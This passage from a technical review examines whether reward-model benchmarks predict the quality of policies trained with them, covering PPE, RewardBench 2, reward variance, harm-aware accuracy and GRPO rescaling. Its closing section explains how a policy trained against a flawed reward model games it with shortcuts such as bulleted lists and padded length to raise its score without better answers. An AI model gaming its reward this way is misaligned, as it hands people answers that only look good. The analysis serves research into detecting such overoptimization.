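| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3% | 61% | 92.0 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained policy, though within that margin, so training with their well-regarded reward models brought no visible benefit. Even the best policy had only a modest lead of 38 points over the untrained one, which means winning about 55% of the votes.

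The RewardBench column shows why Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation. Among the five reward models with a listed score, the four with the highest scores produced the four policies that failed to improve, and the one with the lowest score produced a policy that gained 26 points. Reward-model size didn't help either, since Nemotron, by far the largest of the nine, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

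PPE's own measures predicted the outcome better. Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, and the highest correlation in the main analysis was about 0.77. Among the correctness tests, MATH was the best predictor. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models in PPE had almost no connection with the outcome. Skywork's Gemma model ranked them best of the nine reward models, but the policy trained with it did not improve.

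Frick and colleagues also tried scoring each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average, which raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* draws on this idea to propose leaderboards designed to find a reward model's failures instead of averaging its results. The idea is plausible, but with only nine policies, such a small rise can't confirm it.

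### How much nine policies can establish

The wide confidence interval around the 0.77 comes from converting the correlation r to a scale on which errors roughly follow a bell curve:

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be nearly perfect or too weak to be of much use. The interval comes from Fisher's z-transformation, which gives z = 1.02 with a standard error of 1 / √6, or 0.41, and so a range for z of 0.22 to 1.82. If the observed correlation stayed at 0.77, raising the lower end of the correlation's interval to 0.6 would take about 39 reward models, each with its own policy and its own votes.

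The interval is also valid only if the team chose one measure in advance, but they calculated 74 correlations, using five measures on each of five correctness tests and seven measures on each of seven categories of human votes. If no measure had predictive value and the 74 correlations were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 0.77 by luck would be about 43%. The real chance is lower because the measures overlap considerably, but the highest of 74 correlations will still tend to overstate the true one.

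The result also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models. Overall accuracy on the human votes correlates at 0.71 with the Arena scores in the table above, but at 0.28 when those two are excluded. Four of PPE's authors, including Frick, also worked on Athene. An independent team might have picked a different nine reward models, though the overlap doesn't make the votes any less genuine.

Most of the training prompts come from Chatbot Arena, as do both sets of votes. Wen and colleagues' experiment with reworded prompts suggests that such a close match helps a test predict well, so the test will probably predict less well for a developer whose users ask for other things. Frick and colleagues also warn that their results apply to one starting model and to DPO, and that PPO may place different demands on a reward model.

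### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models, so this estimate is much more precise. The formula above gives an interval of 0.82 to 0.91, which is somewhat too narrow because some of the reward models are closely related.

The correlations for individual domains also made sense. Factuality had the highest correlation with the overall result, perhaps because spotting false statements helps with many kinds of tasks. Math scores predicted results on the two mathematics tests and the programming test especially well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, but none of the seven downstream tests measures the skills they cover.

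The 0.87 correlation depends on the model that wrote the answers, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The team also tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but more of their 16 answers were correct, so it mattered less which one the reward model picked. Results on the downstream tests also no longer correlated with one another. Choosing a weaker model was reasonable for an experiment that needed visible differences, but it leaves open how well the benchmark predicts results for a policy that already does well on the tasks.

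### RewardBench 2 and PPO

The picture changed when the team trained policies. All 17 PPO runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on the nine test tasks. The reward models fall into four groups:

| Group | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
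| Same lineage, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tasks, so their levels aren't comparable.

In the first group, the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced a policy that averaged 60.2, and the one with the highest produced a policy that averaged 59.8. All the policies in the group scored within 1.2 points of each other. Two of the reward models share the same starting model, data, learning rate and length of training, yet their policies differ by 0.8 points. Most of the spread may therefore be ordinary variation between runs, which would leave little for the benchmark to predict.

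The benchmark did identify very bad reward models. The three in the second group learned from deliberately flipped preference data. The worst of them scored 6%, far below chance, and the policy trained with it fell 16 points below its starting level.

The third group had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 selection but, surprisingly, barely improved the policy. The top scorer, at 72.6, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, less than one of the reward models trained on flipped labels did. The three reward models in this group started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage, meaning the same starting model. Sharing a base model was not enough in their experiment, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model but went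 through different post-training. Reward models built from a later stage of Tulu 3 still counted as matching and worked well.

Comparing reward models with the same data and training settings gives an idea of how much a mismatch lowers the policy's average score. With the Tulu and Skywork preference data combined, the policy averaged 60.4 with the Tulu-based reward model, and 54.5 and 55.8 with the two Llama-based ones. With the Tulu data alone, it averaged 59.5 and 60.3 with the Tulu-based reward models and 56.4 with the Llama-based one. The mismatch therefore lowered the average by roughly 3 to 6 points, compared with a total gain of about 6 points from successful training. The gap persisted when the mismatched runs were repeated with a smaller KL penalty.

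A mismatch in the data lowered scores less. The two reward models in the last group had learned only from Skywork's preference data, and the policies trained with them scored about 1.5 to 3 points below the first group's average. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, because PPO used prompts from the Tulu data. But the Tulu data also contains answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT itself, so the better reward models had already learned from answers like those they would later score. This could also explain the gap, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

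The experiment also can't show that lineage matters everywhere, since it covers one policy and three mismatched reward models from a single source. The PPE experiment is a partial counterexample. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B shares a model family with the policy in that experiment but failed to improve it, while InternLM2-7B, from an unrelated family, gave one of the best results. Lineage may matter in PPO but not in DPO, or the finding may be specific to Tulu.

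The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results depends on which reward models are included. It is 0.72 for all 17, but −0.72 without the three trained on flipped labels. The correlation for those 14 is negative because the mismatched reward models happen to have the highest benchmark scores, not because higher accuracy makes PPO results worse. Among the nine models in the first group, the correlation is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a group.

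Other benchmarks show the same pattern. Leaving out the three reward models trained on flipped labels, Malik and colleagues' published scores give these correlations:

| Benchmark | With best-of-16 results | With PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |

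With 14 reward models, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.53 to be statistically significant. All five benchmarks correlated positively with best-of-16 results, although RewardBench's correlation could be due to chance. None of them would have helped a developer choose among these 14 models for PPO. RewardBench 2 was not the best predictor of best-of-16 results in this small group, despite its correlation of 0.87 in the larger one.

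### Why best-of-N is easier to predict

Best-of-N results, like ranking accuracy, depend only on the order of the scores. A reward model that doubled all its scores, or widened the gaps between the scores of the best answers, would still select the same answer. In PPO, the size of the gaps also matters. This is one reason accuracy alone may be a poor measure of how well a reward model trains a policy, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues.

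Best-of-N also limits the damage from a reward model's mistake, because selection can make an answer at most N times as likely. If the policy produces a certain kind of nonsense once in a million answers, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in a million, even if the reward model gives it the highest score. PPO can keep raising the probability of the same nonsense until the policy produces it routinely.

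Frick and colleagues argue that best-of-32 sampling moves about as far from the starting model as PPO does. The KL divergence is about 2.5 for best-of-32 and 1.8 for best-of-16, by the formula Wen and colleagues use, ln N − (N − 1)/N. A short or tightly penalized PPO run may stay that close to the starting model, but a longer run can move much further away.

As the policy improves, the reward model has to make different comparisons. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers better predicted best-of-N results, while accuracy on pairs of very good and middling answers better predicted PPO results. This is probably because PPO training moves the policy toward answers that the gold reward ranks highly. Many benchmark pairs set a sound answer against a clearly faulty one, which is closer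 to the comparison that predicted best-of-N results.

PPO also trains one network on prompts from different subjects, so reward errors on chat prompts can affect how the policy answers math questions. Best-of-N handles each prompt separately. In the same experiment, a reward model's accuracy on math prompts correlated at 0.61 with its best-of-N result on math, but at only 0.15 with its PPO result on math.

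Part of the difference comes from measurement. All 113 reward models in the best-of-16 test ranked the same stored answers, so sampling luck affected them all alike. Each PPO run generates its own answers and has its own random variation, which weakens any correlation with a benchmark.

PPE's training experiment falls between the two methods. DPO changes the policy's weights, as PPO does, but each reward model only ranked 16 answers from the policy before training and scored none of its answers during training. A reward model can do well under those conditions and still fail in PPO. In the last row of the table above, accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of best-of-16 results among the benchmarks but did not predict PPO results, which fits this reading.

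### The effect of tasks and judges

The correlation between benchmark scores and policy quality also depends on how researchers measure policy quality. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* compares policies trained with reward models of different sizes. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, led to the best style-adjusted score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. Training with the 7-billion-parameter model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer. The 72-billion-parameter model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. On programming tests, the choice of reward model changed the results by less than 1%, so researchers who used only those tests would have concluded that the choice hardly matters.

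The strongest recent correlations come from tasks with checkable answers. *PRIME* (2026) tested verifiers, which are models that judge whether a solution is correct, on a mathematics and engineering benchmark. It also trained policies with a selection of these verifiers and compared the results with the verifiers' benchmark accuracy. Accuracy accounted for 93.7% of the variation among 8-billion-parameter policies and 92.0% among 14-billion-parameter ones, equivalent to correlations of about 0.97 and 0.96. Here the benchmark, the reward and the final test all measure whether an answer is correct. The result probably doesn't carry over to advice or creative writing, where each of the three may reflect a different idea of quality.

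A convenient measure of reply quality can also distort the comparison. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on long counseling conversations and checks its rankings against best-of-16 results from four policies. It measures the quality of the selected replies with BERTScore, which compares a text with a reference text. The paper acknowledges that this is a surface-level measure that does not fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. Reward models will do better on it if they favor replies that resemble the references over equally good replies in different words. The paper offers no evidence from training.

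The measured agreement between benchmark scores and later results depends on the statistic used. For the six reward models in *Personalized RewardBench*, the agreement between benchmark and best-of-16 rankings is 0.92 by NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a list, and 0.26 by Spearman correlation. Agreement also depends on how widely the reward models' scores vary. *R-Align* reports a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy on HelpSteer3 and training results, for reward models whose accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%. Such a narrow range makes any correlation hard to detect, but a developer choosing among good candidates has to decide between models with scores this close.

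The RewardBench 2 experiment compares reward models using each one's best checkpoint. This fairly measures how much a reward model can achieve, but it hides cases in which the policy improved at first and then got worse. A reward model that works well only for a short time or with carefully chosen settings can look as good as one that works reliably, and the difference would matter to a developer who can do only one training run.

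## Why equally accurate reward models train differently

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores or how often the policy produces the answers that the reward model gets wrong, and both affect training. Two papers from the same group at Princeton University examine these effects. One shows that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train the policy very slowly. The other shows that some of a reward model's mistakes are harmless and that a few even speed up training.

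### The spread of the scores

Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt and produces each a third of the time. One reward model scores the answers 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both put the answers in the same order, so they have the same ranking accuracy, and their scores both average 0.5.

A language model computes internal numbers called logits and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the total. In the simplest case, each answer has its own logit. The gradient, which determines how far training moves each logit, is then

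gradient for an answer = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

For the best answer, this gives 1/3 × 0.5, or 0.167, with the first reward model and 1/3 × 0.01, or 0.0033, with the second. After one training step of size 1, the probabilities are:

| Answer | Before training | After a step with scores 1.0, 0.5, 0 | After a step with scores 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
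| Best | 33.3% | 39.0% | 33.4% |
| Middle | 33.3% | 33.0% | 33.3% |
| Worst | 33.3% | 28.0% | 33.2% |

With a KL penalty, the narrow scores also limit how much the policy can ever improve. According to the formula behind DPO, at β = 0.05 a policy trained on the wide scores eventually gives the best answer a probability of over 99.9%, while one trained on the narrow scores never gives it more than about 40%.

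*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Razin, Wang and colleagues, generalizes this example using reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, with each answer weighted by how often the policy produces it. The variance is 0.167 for the wide scores and 0.000067 for the narrow ones, a 2,500-fold difference.

Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to 1 / (reward variance)^(1/3), with the variance averaged over the training prompts. They also show that a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly. The minimum time applies to raising the gold reward as well as the reward model's own score. A 2,500-fold drop in variance makes it about 14 times as long, or 50 times as long under a stronger bound for policies with a separate logit for each answer.

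Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can make training arbitrarily slow if its scores fall within a small enough range. Conversely, a reward model can give one very good answer a high score, rank all the others in the wrong order, and still improve the policy quickly, as long as the policy already produces the good answer reasonably often. With 1,000 possible answers, such a reward model gets at most 0.2% of pairs right.

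Both reward models in the proof are unrealistic. The proof shows that accuracy alone can't guarantee fast training, not that accuracy is a disadvantage. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well and others badly. For best-of-N selection, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Testing reward variance

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold reward and the small open model Pythia-2.8B as the policy. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labeled by ArmoRM. Each reward model used a different mix of prompts with pairs of the policy's own answers and prompts with pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They built a sixth reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance by multiplying the gold reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change the order of the answers to each prompt.

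Reward variance depends on the scale of the scores, so the team standardized the reward models by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 of the policy's answers to 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so the reward variance is roughly the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't help the policy choose an answer.

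| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy with RLOO, using each reward model in three runs. The reward model with perfect ranking and low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, one imperfect reward model even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. In longer runs, however, the gold reward leveled off sooner with imperfect reward models and could fall, a problem known as overoptimization.

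Among the five trained reward models, those with the highest variance were also the most accurate on the policy's own answers, so either property could explain their success. Comparing the gold reward with its low-variance copy isolates the effect of variance better, since only the spread of the scores differs.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment in three other settings. The table shows how well each measure correlated with the increase in gold reward after one epoch, across the six reward models in each setting:

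| Setting | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, with a different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

(The accuracy in the last column covers both the policy's answers and the UltraFeedback answers.)

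With six reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Variance alone reached that level only in the main experiment. The average of variance and accuracy did better in every setting, which makes sense because a reward model needs a signal that is both clear and correct. In the third setting, the five trained reward models had similar variances, so variance could explain little. The low correlations for accuracy are partly due to the design, because every setting includes a reward model that the team built to be accurate but ineffective.

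### How far GRPO's rescaling helps

A developer could remove the difference between the two reward models in the first example by multiplying the narrow scores by 50. The original form of GRPO does this kind of rescaling automatically when it divides by the spread of a group's scores. If a group contains one of each of the three answers, the rescaled scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22 for both reward models. Subtracting the average alone, a step GRPO shares with RLOO, would not remove the difference. As *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) explains, subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt can reduce the noise in the estimated gradient but leaves the exact gradient unchanged.

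The same division would largely remove the effect shown in Razin and colleagues' clearest demonstration. GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt, so the factor of 0.001 in their low-variance reward model would cancel out. Apart from rounding and the effect of the KL penalty, that model should then train the policy about as well as the gold reward does.

However, variance can also be low because the policy rarely produces a good answer. Suppose an excellent answer appears once in 1,000 attempts, and a reward model gives it 1 and everything else 0. A group of eight answers will include the excellent one less than 1% of the time. In all other groups, every score is 0, so there are no differences to rescale.

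Rescaling can also turn noise into a strong signal. The squares of the rescaled scores always sum to the size of the group, no matter how close together the original scores were. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) uses this fact to analyze evolution strategies, a training method that tries random changes to a model's weights and favors those that score well. Even when the reward has nothing to do with the changes, the weights keep moving by the same typical amount. The same arithmetic applies to GRPO. If the scores of four equally good answers differ by 0.001 because of small quirks in wording, GRPO gives the differences as much weight as if they were large. With two answers per group, the rescaled scores are always +1 and −1, so GRPO uses only their order.

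Low variance isn't always a fault. Equally good answers, like those in RewardBench 2's Ties domain, should get almost the same score, and rescaling the scores removes the information that the choice between these answers hardly matters.

A developer can also increase the average variance by choosing different prompts. For a basic form of policy-gradient training, *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement on a prompt has a lower bound proportional to that prompt's reward variance. The paper extends the analysis to GRPO and uses it to favor high-variance prompts in training. But improvement here means a higher score from the reward model, so the theorem can't guarantee better answers if the reward model is wrong.

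Razin and colleagues used GRPO to train three small policies with four public reward models, and the results still differed between reward models. With Pythia-1B as the policy, the gold reward rose by 0.13 with the best reward model and by 0.07 with the worst, and the best one had the lowest variance of the four. Because these reward models also differ in accuracy, and the GRPO runs didn't include the low-variance copy of the gold reward, the experiments don't show how much of the original problem remains after rescaling.

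Multiplying every score by the same constant seems to help less. In preliminary experiments, it did not change the trends the team had found. They note that when the variance is low, noise may dominate the estimated gradient, and multiplication amplifies the noise along with the signal.

### When a wrong score helps

Reward variance measures how strongly the scores can move the policy, but not whether they move it toward better answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shang, Strauss and colleagues, therefore examines individual mistakes in the scores. It comes from the same group as the reward variance paper, with four authors in common.

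The analysis starts from the product in the first example, which can be called an answer's push:

push = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

Language models don't have a separate logit for every answer. They use shared features, so training on one answer also affects similar ones. In the paper's simplified setting, with features of equal size:

rate of change of an answer's logit = its own push + the sum over other answers of (their push × their similarity to it)

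If the answers are unrelated, the second part disappears, and an answer's logit rises whenever the answer scores above average. But because probabilities must add up to 100%, its probability rises only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average logit.

In Shang and colleagues' example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and three bad answers have −1. The policy starts by producing the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50%, and each bad one 15%. The average reward is

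0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0

The push is 0.05 for the best answer and 0.40 for the mediocre one. Although the best answer has a higher reward, the mediocre one starts with ten times its probability, so its logit rises eight times as fast. Now suppose that the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average falls to −0.9, and the push becomes 0.095 for the best answer and −0.05 for the mediocre one. The table shows how quickly each probability changes at the start, relative to its current size, per unit of training time:

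| Answer | Starting probability | With the true rewards | With the mediocre answer scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | −8.5% | +12.2% |
| Mediocre | 50% | +26.5% | −2.3% |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −28.5% | +1.2% |

With the true rewards, the best answer becomes *less* likely at first because the mediocre one gains probability at its expense. Progress then stalls. If the policy produces the mediocre answer 99% of the time and the best one 1%, the average reward is 0.802, so neither answer's push is larger than 0.002. The probability of the best answer then grows by only about 0.4% of its current value per unit of time, compared with 12.2% at the start with the wrong score. The wrong score helps because it keeps the policy from settling on the mediocre answer.

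Choosing by initial reward variance would have led to the wrong choice here, since the variance starts at 0.82 with the true rewards and only 0.19 with the mistake. It later falls to about 0.0004, once the policy produces the mediocre answer 99% of the time. Measuring variance only before training can't reveal this drop.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can become arbitrarily long as the starting probability p of the best answer approaches zero. Training time is at least proportional to 1/p^(14/13) with the true rewards and at most proportional to 1/p with the mistake. A tenfold drop in p increases the guaranteed ratio between the two times by only about 19%, but the actual gap may be much larger.

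Similarity between the answers can change the result. If the mediocre answer closely resembles the best one, learning to produce it can also make the best answer more likely, so giving the mediocre answer a low score may do harm. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay gets longer, and the policy may never reach the best answer.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort reward errors into three categories:

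| Mistake | Category | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful | The policy may learn to produce the bad answer |
| A bad answer that the policy often produces gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy may stall on it |
| An answer has the wrong score, but still one below the policy's average | Benign | The answer generally doesn't become more likely, so little changes unless it was the best one |
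| An answer that the policy almost never produces has the wrong score | Benign | The answer is too rare to affect training much |
| A mediocre answer that the policy often produces gets a low score | Beneficial | The policy may reach the best answer sooner |

Whether a reward model's mistake is harmful or harmless depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A middling score for a bad answer may be harmless if the policy rarely produces that answer, but harmful if it produces it half the time.

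The claim about rare answers holds only for a limited amount of training, because in the paper's formula, the starting probability below which an answer counts as safe shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. A nonsense answer that is rare at first but scores highly may therefore do no harm in a short run and still dominate the model's outputs in a long one.

Some evidence that real policies can stall this way comes from tasks where a program computes the reward. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to meet two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward scheme gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one. With the scheme that required both,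 the policy learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both schemes usually worked. The starting probabilities don't explain everything, since in some cases the policy learned both constraints with partial credit even though one was much easier. All these runs used GRPO, so its rescaling doesn't prevent the stall, because dividing a group's scores by the same number doesn't change the relative sizes of the updates.

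### Harm-aware accuracy

In a normal preference dataset, nobody knows the true reward of each answer, so a developer can't sort every mistake into these categories. But the developer can recognize one kind of mistake that is probably benign: a rejected answer that scores above the chosen one but below the policy's average. Harm-aware accuracy does not count such cases as errors. It is the share of test items for which

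highest score of a rejected answer < the larger of (score of the chosen answer, average score of the policy's own answers)

If an item's chosen answer scores 0.3, its rejected answer scores 0.4, and the policy's answers average 0.5, standard accuracy counts an error because the rejected answer scores higher than the chosen one. Harm-aware accuracy compares the rejected answer's score with the larger of the chosen answer's score and the policy's average. Here the larger is 0.5, so the item counts as correct. If the policy's average were 0.35, both measures would count an error.

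In this example, both answers score below average, so training will tend to make both less likely. This is harmless if the policy already produces better answers. But if the chosen answer is better than anything the policy normally produces, its low score is a serious mistake that harm-aware accuracy does not count.

The measure requires the policy's average score for each prompt, which Shang and colleagues estimate from ten sampled answers. Sampling takes much less compute than a training run, and the same answers can be reused to test any number of reward models. They also tried giving more weight to items whose answers the policy was likely to write, but this did not consistently help.

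### Thirteen reward models and four policies

To test harm-aware accuracy, Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, using RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 156 training runs. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 30.6 to 84.1. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward, both to relabel the preference pairs for calculating accuracy and to measure how much each policy improved.

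The published results give the approximate Spearman correlations below between each measure and the increase in gold reward. The last two columns show what a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on that measure, as a share of the largest increase available:

| Policy | Correlation, standard accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Loss, standard accuracy | Loss, harm-aware accuracy |
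|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | just under 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better for the two Llama policies, where it identified the best reward model. It led to a worse choice for OLMo and made no difference for Qwen. Qwen's initial answers probably scored so low that few rejected answers fell below their average, which made the two measures almost identical.

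No correlation reached 0.4, and with 13 reward models a Spearman correlation needs to be about 0.56 to be statistically significant. The test therefore supports the idea that some ranking errors matter less than others, but it isn't a reliable way to choose a reward model. Shang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest that rankings of answers may contain too little information about the gold reward for any measure based on them to work well.

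The choice of test items mattered more than the formula. Results were worse when the team measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, still using ArmoRM's labels. The correlation for standard accuracy was negative for three of the four policies and reached about −0.9 for OLMo. A developer who picked the reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy would have chosen almost the worst one for OLMo.

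One of the experiment's main weaknesses is its use of ArmoRM as the gold reward. A policy may seem to improve because its reward model shares ArmoRM's preferences. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the team repeated the evaluation with a different gold reward, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Five other reward models from the same Skywork series then took the top five places, up from about fifth to ninth with ArmoRM. Results varied considerably between runs, but this pattern suggests that a gold reward model may give higher scores to policies trained with related reward models. Harm-aware accuracy still did better than standard accuracy, and the paper reports similar trends when a GPT model judged the policies or the prompts came from WildChat.

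The theory behind the measure is also heavily simplified. It assumes exact gradients and a linear softmax policy, in which each answer has fixed features and training adjusts only the weights on them. Real language models also change the features as they learn. The theory covers only one prompt, so it can't describe how a reward error on one prompt changes answers to another. The experiments used policies with at most 3 billion parameters, and larger policies may respond differently.

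### The best reward model depends on the policy

Both papers conclude that a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another. Razin and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers. One reward model gives a high score only to the first, and another only to the second. A policy that already writes the first answer fairly often will learn quickly from the first reward model but almost nothing from the second, because it almost never writes the second answer. For a policy that usually writes the second answer, the reverse is true.

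InternLM2-1.8B, the outlier in the Personalized RewardBench experiment, provides the most dramatic example in practice. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, its standard accuracy on the training prompts was always 82.8%, because the test pairs were the same for every policy. The results of training with it could hardly have been more different:

| Policy | Change in gold reward | Place among 13 reward models | Win rate against the untrained policy |
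|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.28 | 1st | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.22 | 13th | 70% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.97 | 13th | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.95 | 13th | 1% |

Win rates judged by a GPT model confirm the two collapses, but not every detail of the ranking. For OLMo, policies trained with three other reward models had higher win rates than the one trained with InternLM2-1.8B, whose lead in gold reward was small. The result for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was also far from a failure, since the trained policy still won most comparisons. But no benchmark score for the reward model alone could have predicted both an improvement for OLMo and a collapse for the smaller Llama policy.

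Other reward models showed smaller differences. Razin and colleagues used RLOO to train six policies with each of four public reward models. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest RewardBench score, gave the largest increase in gold reward for four of the six policies. The ranking changed most clearly between two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best reward model for a version fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, with an increase of 0.32 compared with 0.28 for the next best, but the worst for Meta's instruction-tuned version. The two policies share a base model, so even a difference in fine-tuning can change which reward model works best.

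The same experiment shows the risk of choosing a reward model by variance alone. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and its own score rose the most in training. But it was the least accurate of the four reward models on the policies' answers, and training with it ranked third or last in gold reward every time.

The variance was also much lower for the instruction-tuned policies. Across the four reward models, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.34 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.50 to 0.64 for the other version. Instruction tuning probably made the answers to each prompt more alike, so the reward models had smaller differences to score. A reward model that works well early in post-training may therefore become less useful as the policy improves.

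The benefit of a shared lineage in the RewardBench 2 experiment is another example of how a reward model's quality can depend on the policy. If it does, no single ranking can suit every developer. A general leaderboard can still help developers avoid reward models that fail with almost any policy, such as those trained on flipped labels. But its order for the rest may be wrong for a particular developer, and testing on more items of the same kind won't correct it. A leaderboard could publish a separate ranking for each popular policy, but those rankings would apply only to the policy as it was at the start of training.

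## Shortcuts, overoptimization and the tests for them

A reward model can score answers by a cue that often accompanies quality, such as length or a bulleted list, instead of by quality. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut or a spurious correlation. Relying on the cue may do little harm in a fixed test, where the better answer usually has it. In training, it can ruin a policy, because adding the cue is usually easier than writing a better answer.

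### How training finds a shortcut

Suppose a reward model judges quality perfectly but adds 0.5 to the score of any answer with a bulleted list. The bonus causes a mistake on a test pair only if just the worse answer has a list and the true gap in quality is smaller than 0.5. If one pair in ten has a list only in the worse answer, and the gap is that small in half of those pairs, the reward model still scores 95%. That would have put it near the top of RewardBench in late 2024.

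In training, the policy can add 0.5 to the score of each answer by including a list, without improving the content. The damage from this cue is limited because once every answer has a list, the policy can't gain any more from it. But if every extra 100 words add 0.2 to the score, the policy can keep gaining by padding its answers until a penalty or a maximum length stops it.

Fixed tests tend to miss this because the models that wrote the test answers were never trained against the reward model being tested, so the answers contain the cue only in ordinary amounts. Relying on the cue can even raise the test score. PPE's voters preferred the longer answer more often than not, so a moderate bias toward length improves a reward model's score there. RM-Bench's style controls do expose such biases, but only for length and Markdown.

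Random errors have a different effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which the reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise and both follow bell curves:

expected rise in gold reward = rise in the score × variance of the gold reward / (variance of the gold reward + variance of the noise)

If the two variances are equal, the policy's true quality rises half as much as its score, but it never falls. If true quality does fall while the score rises, there must be another cause, such as noise that doesn't follow a bell curve or systematic faults in the reward model that the policy can exploit.

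### The 2022 experiment

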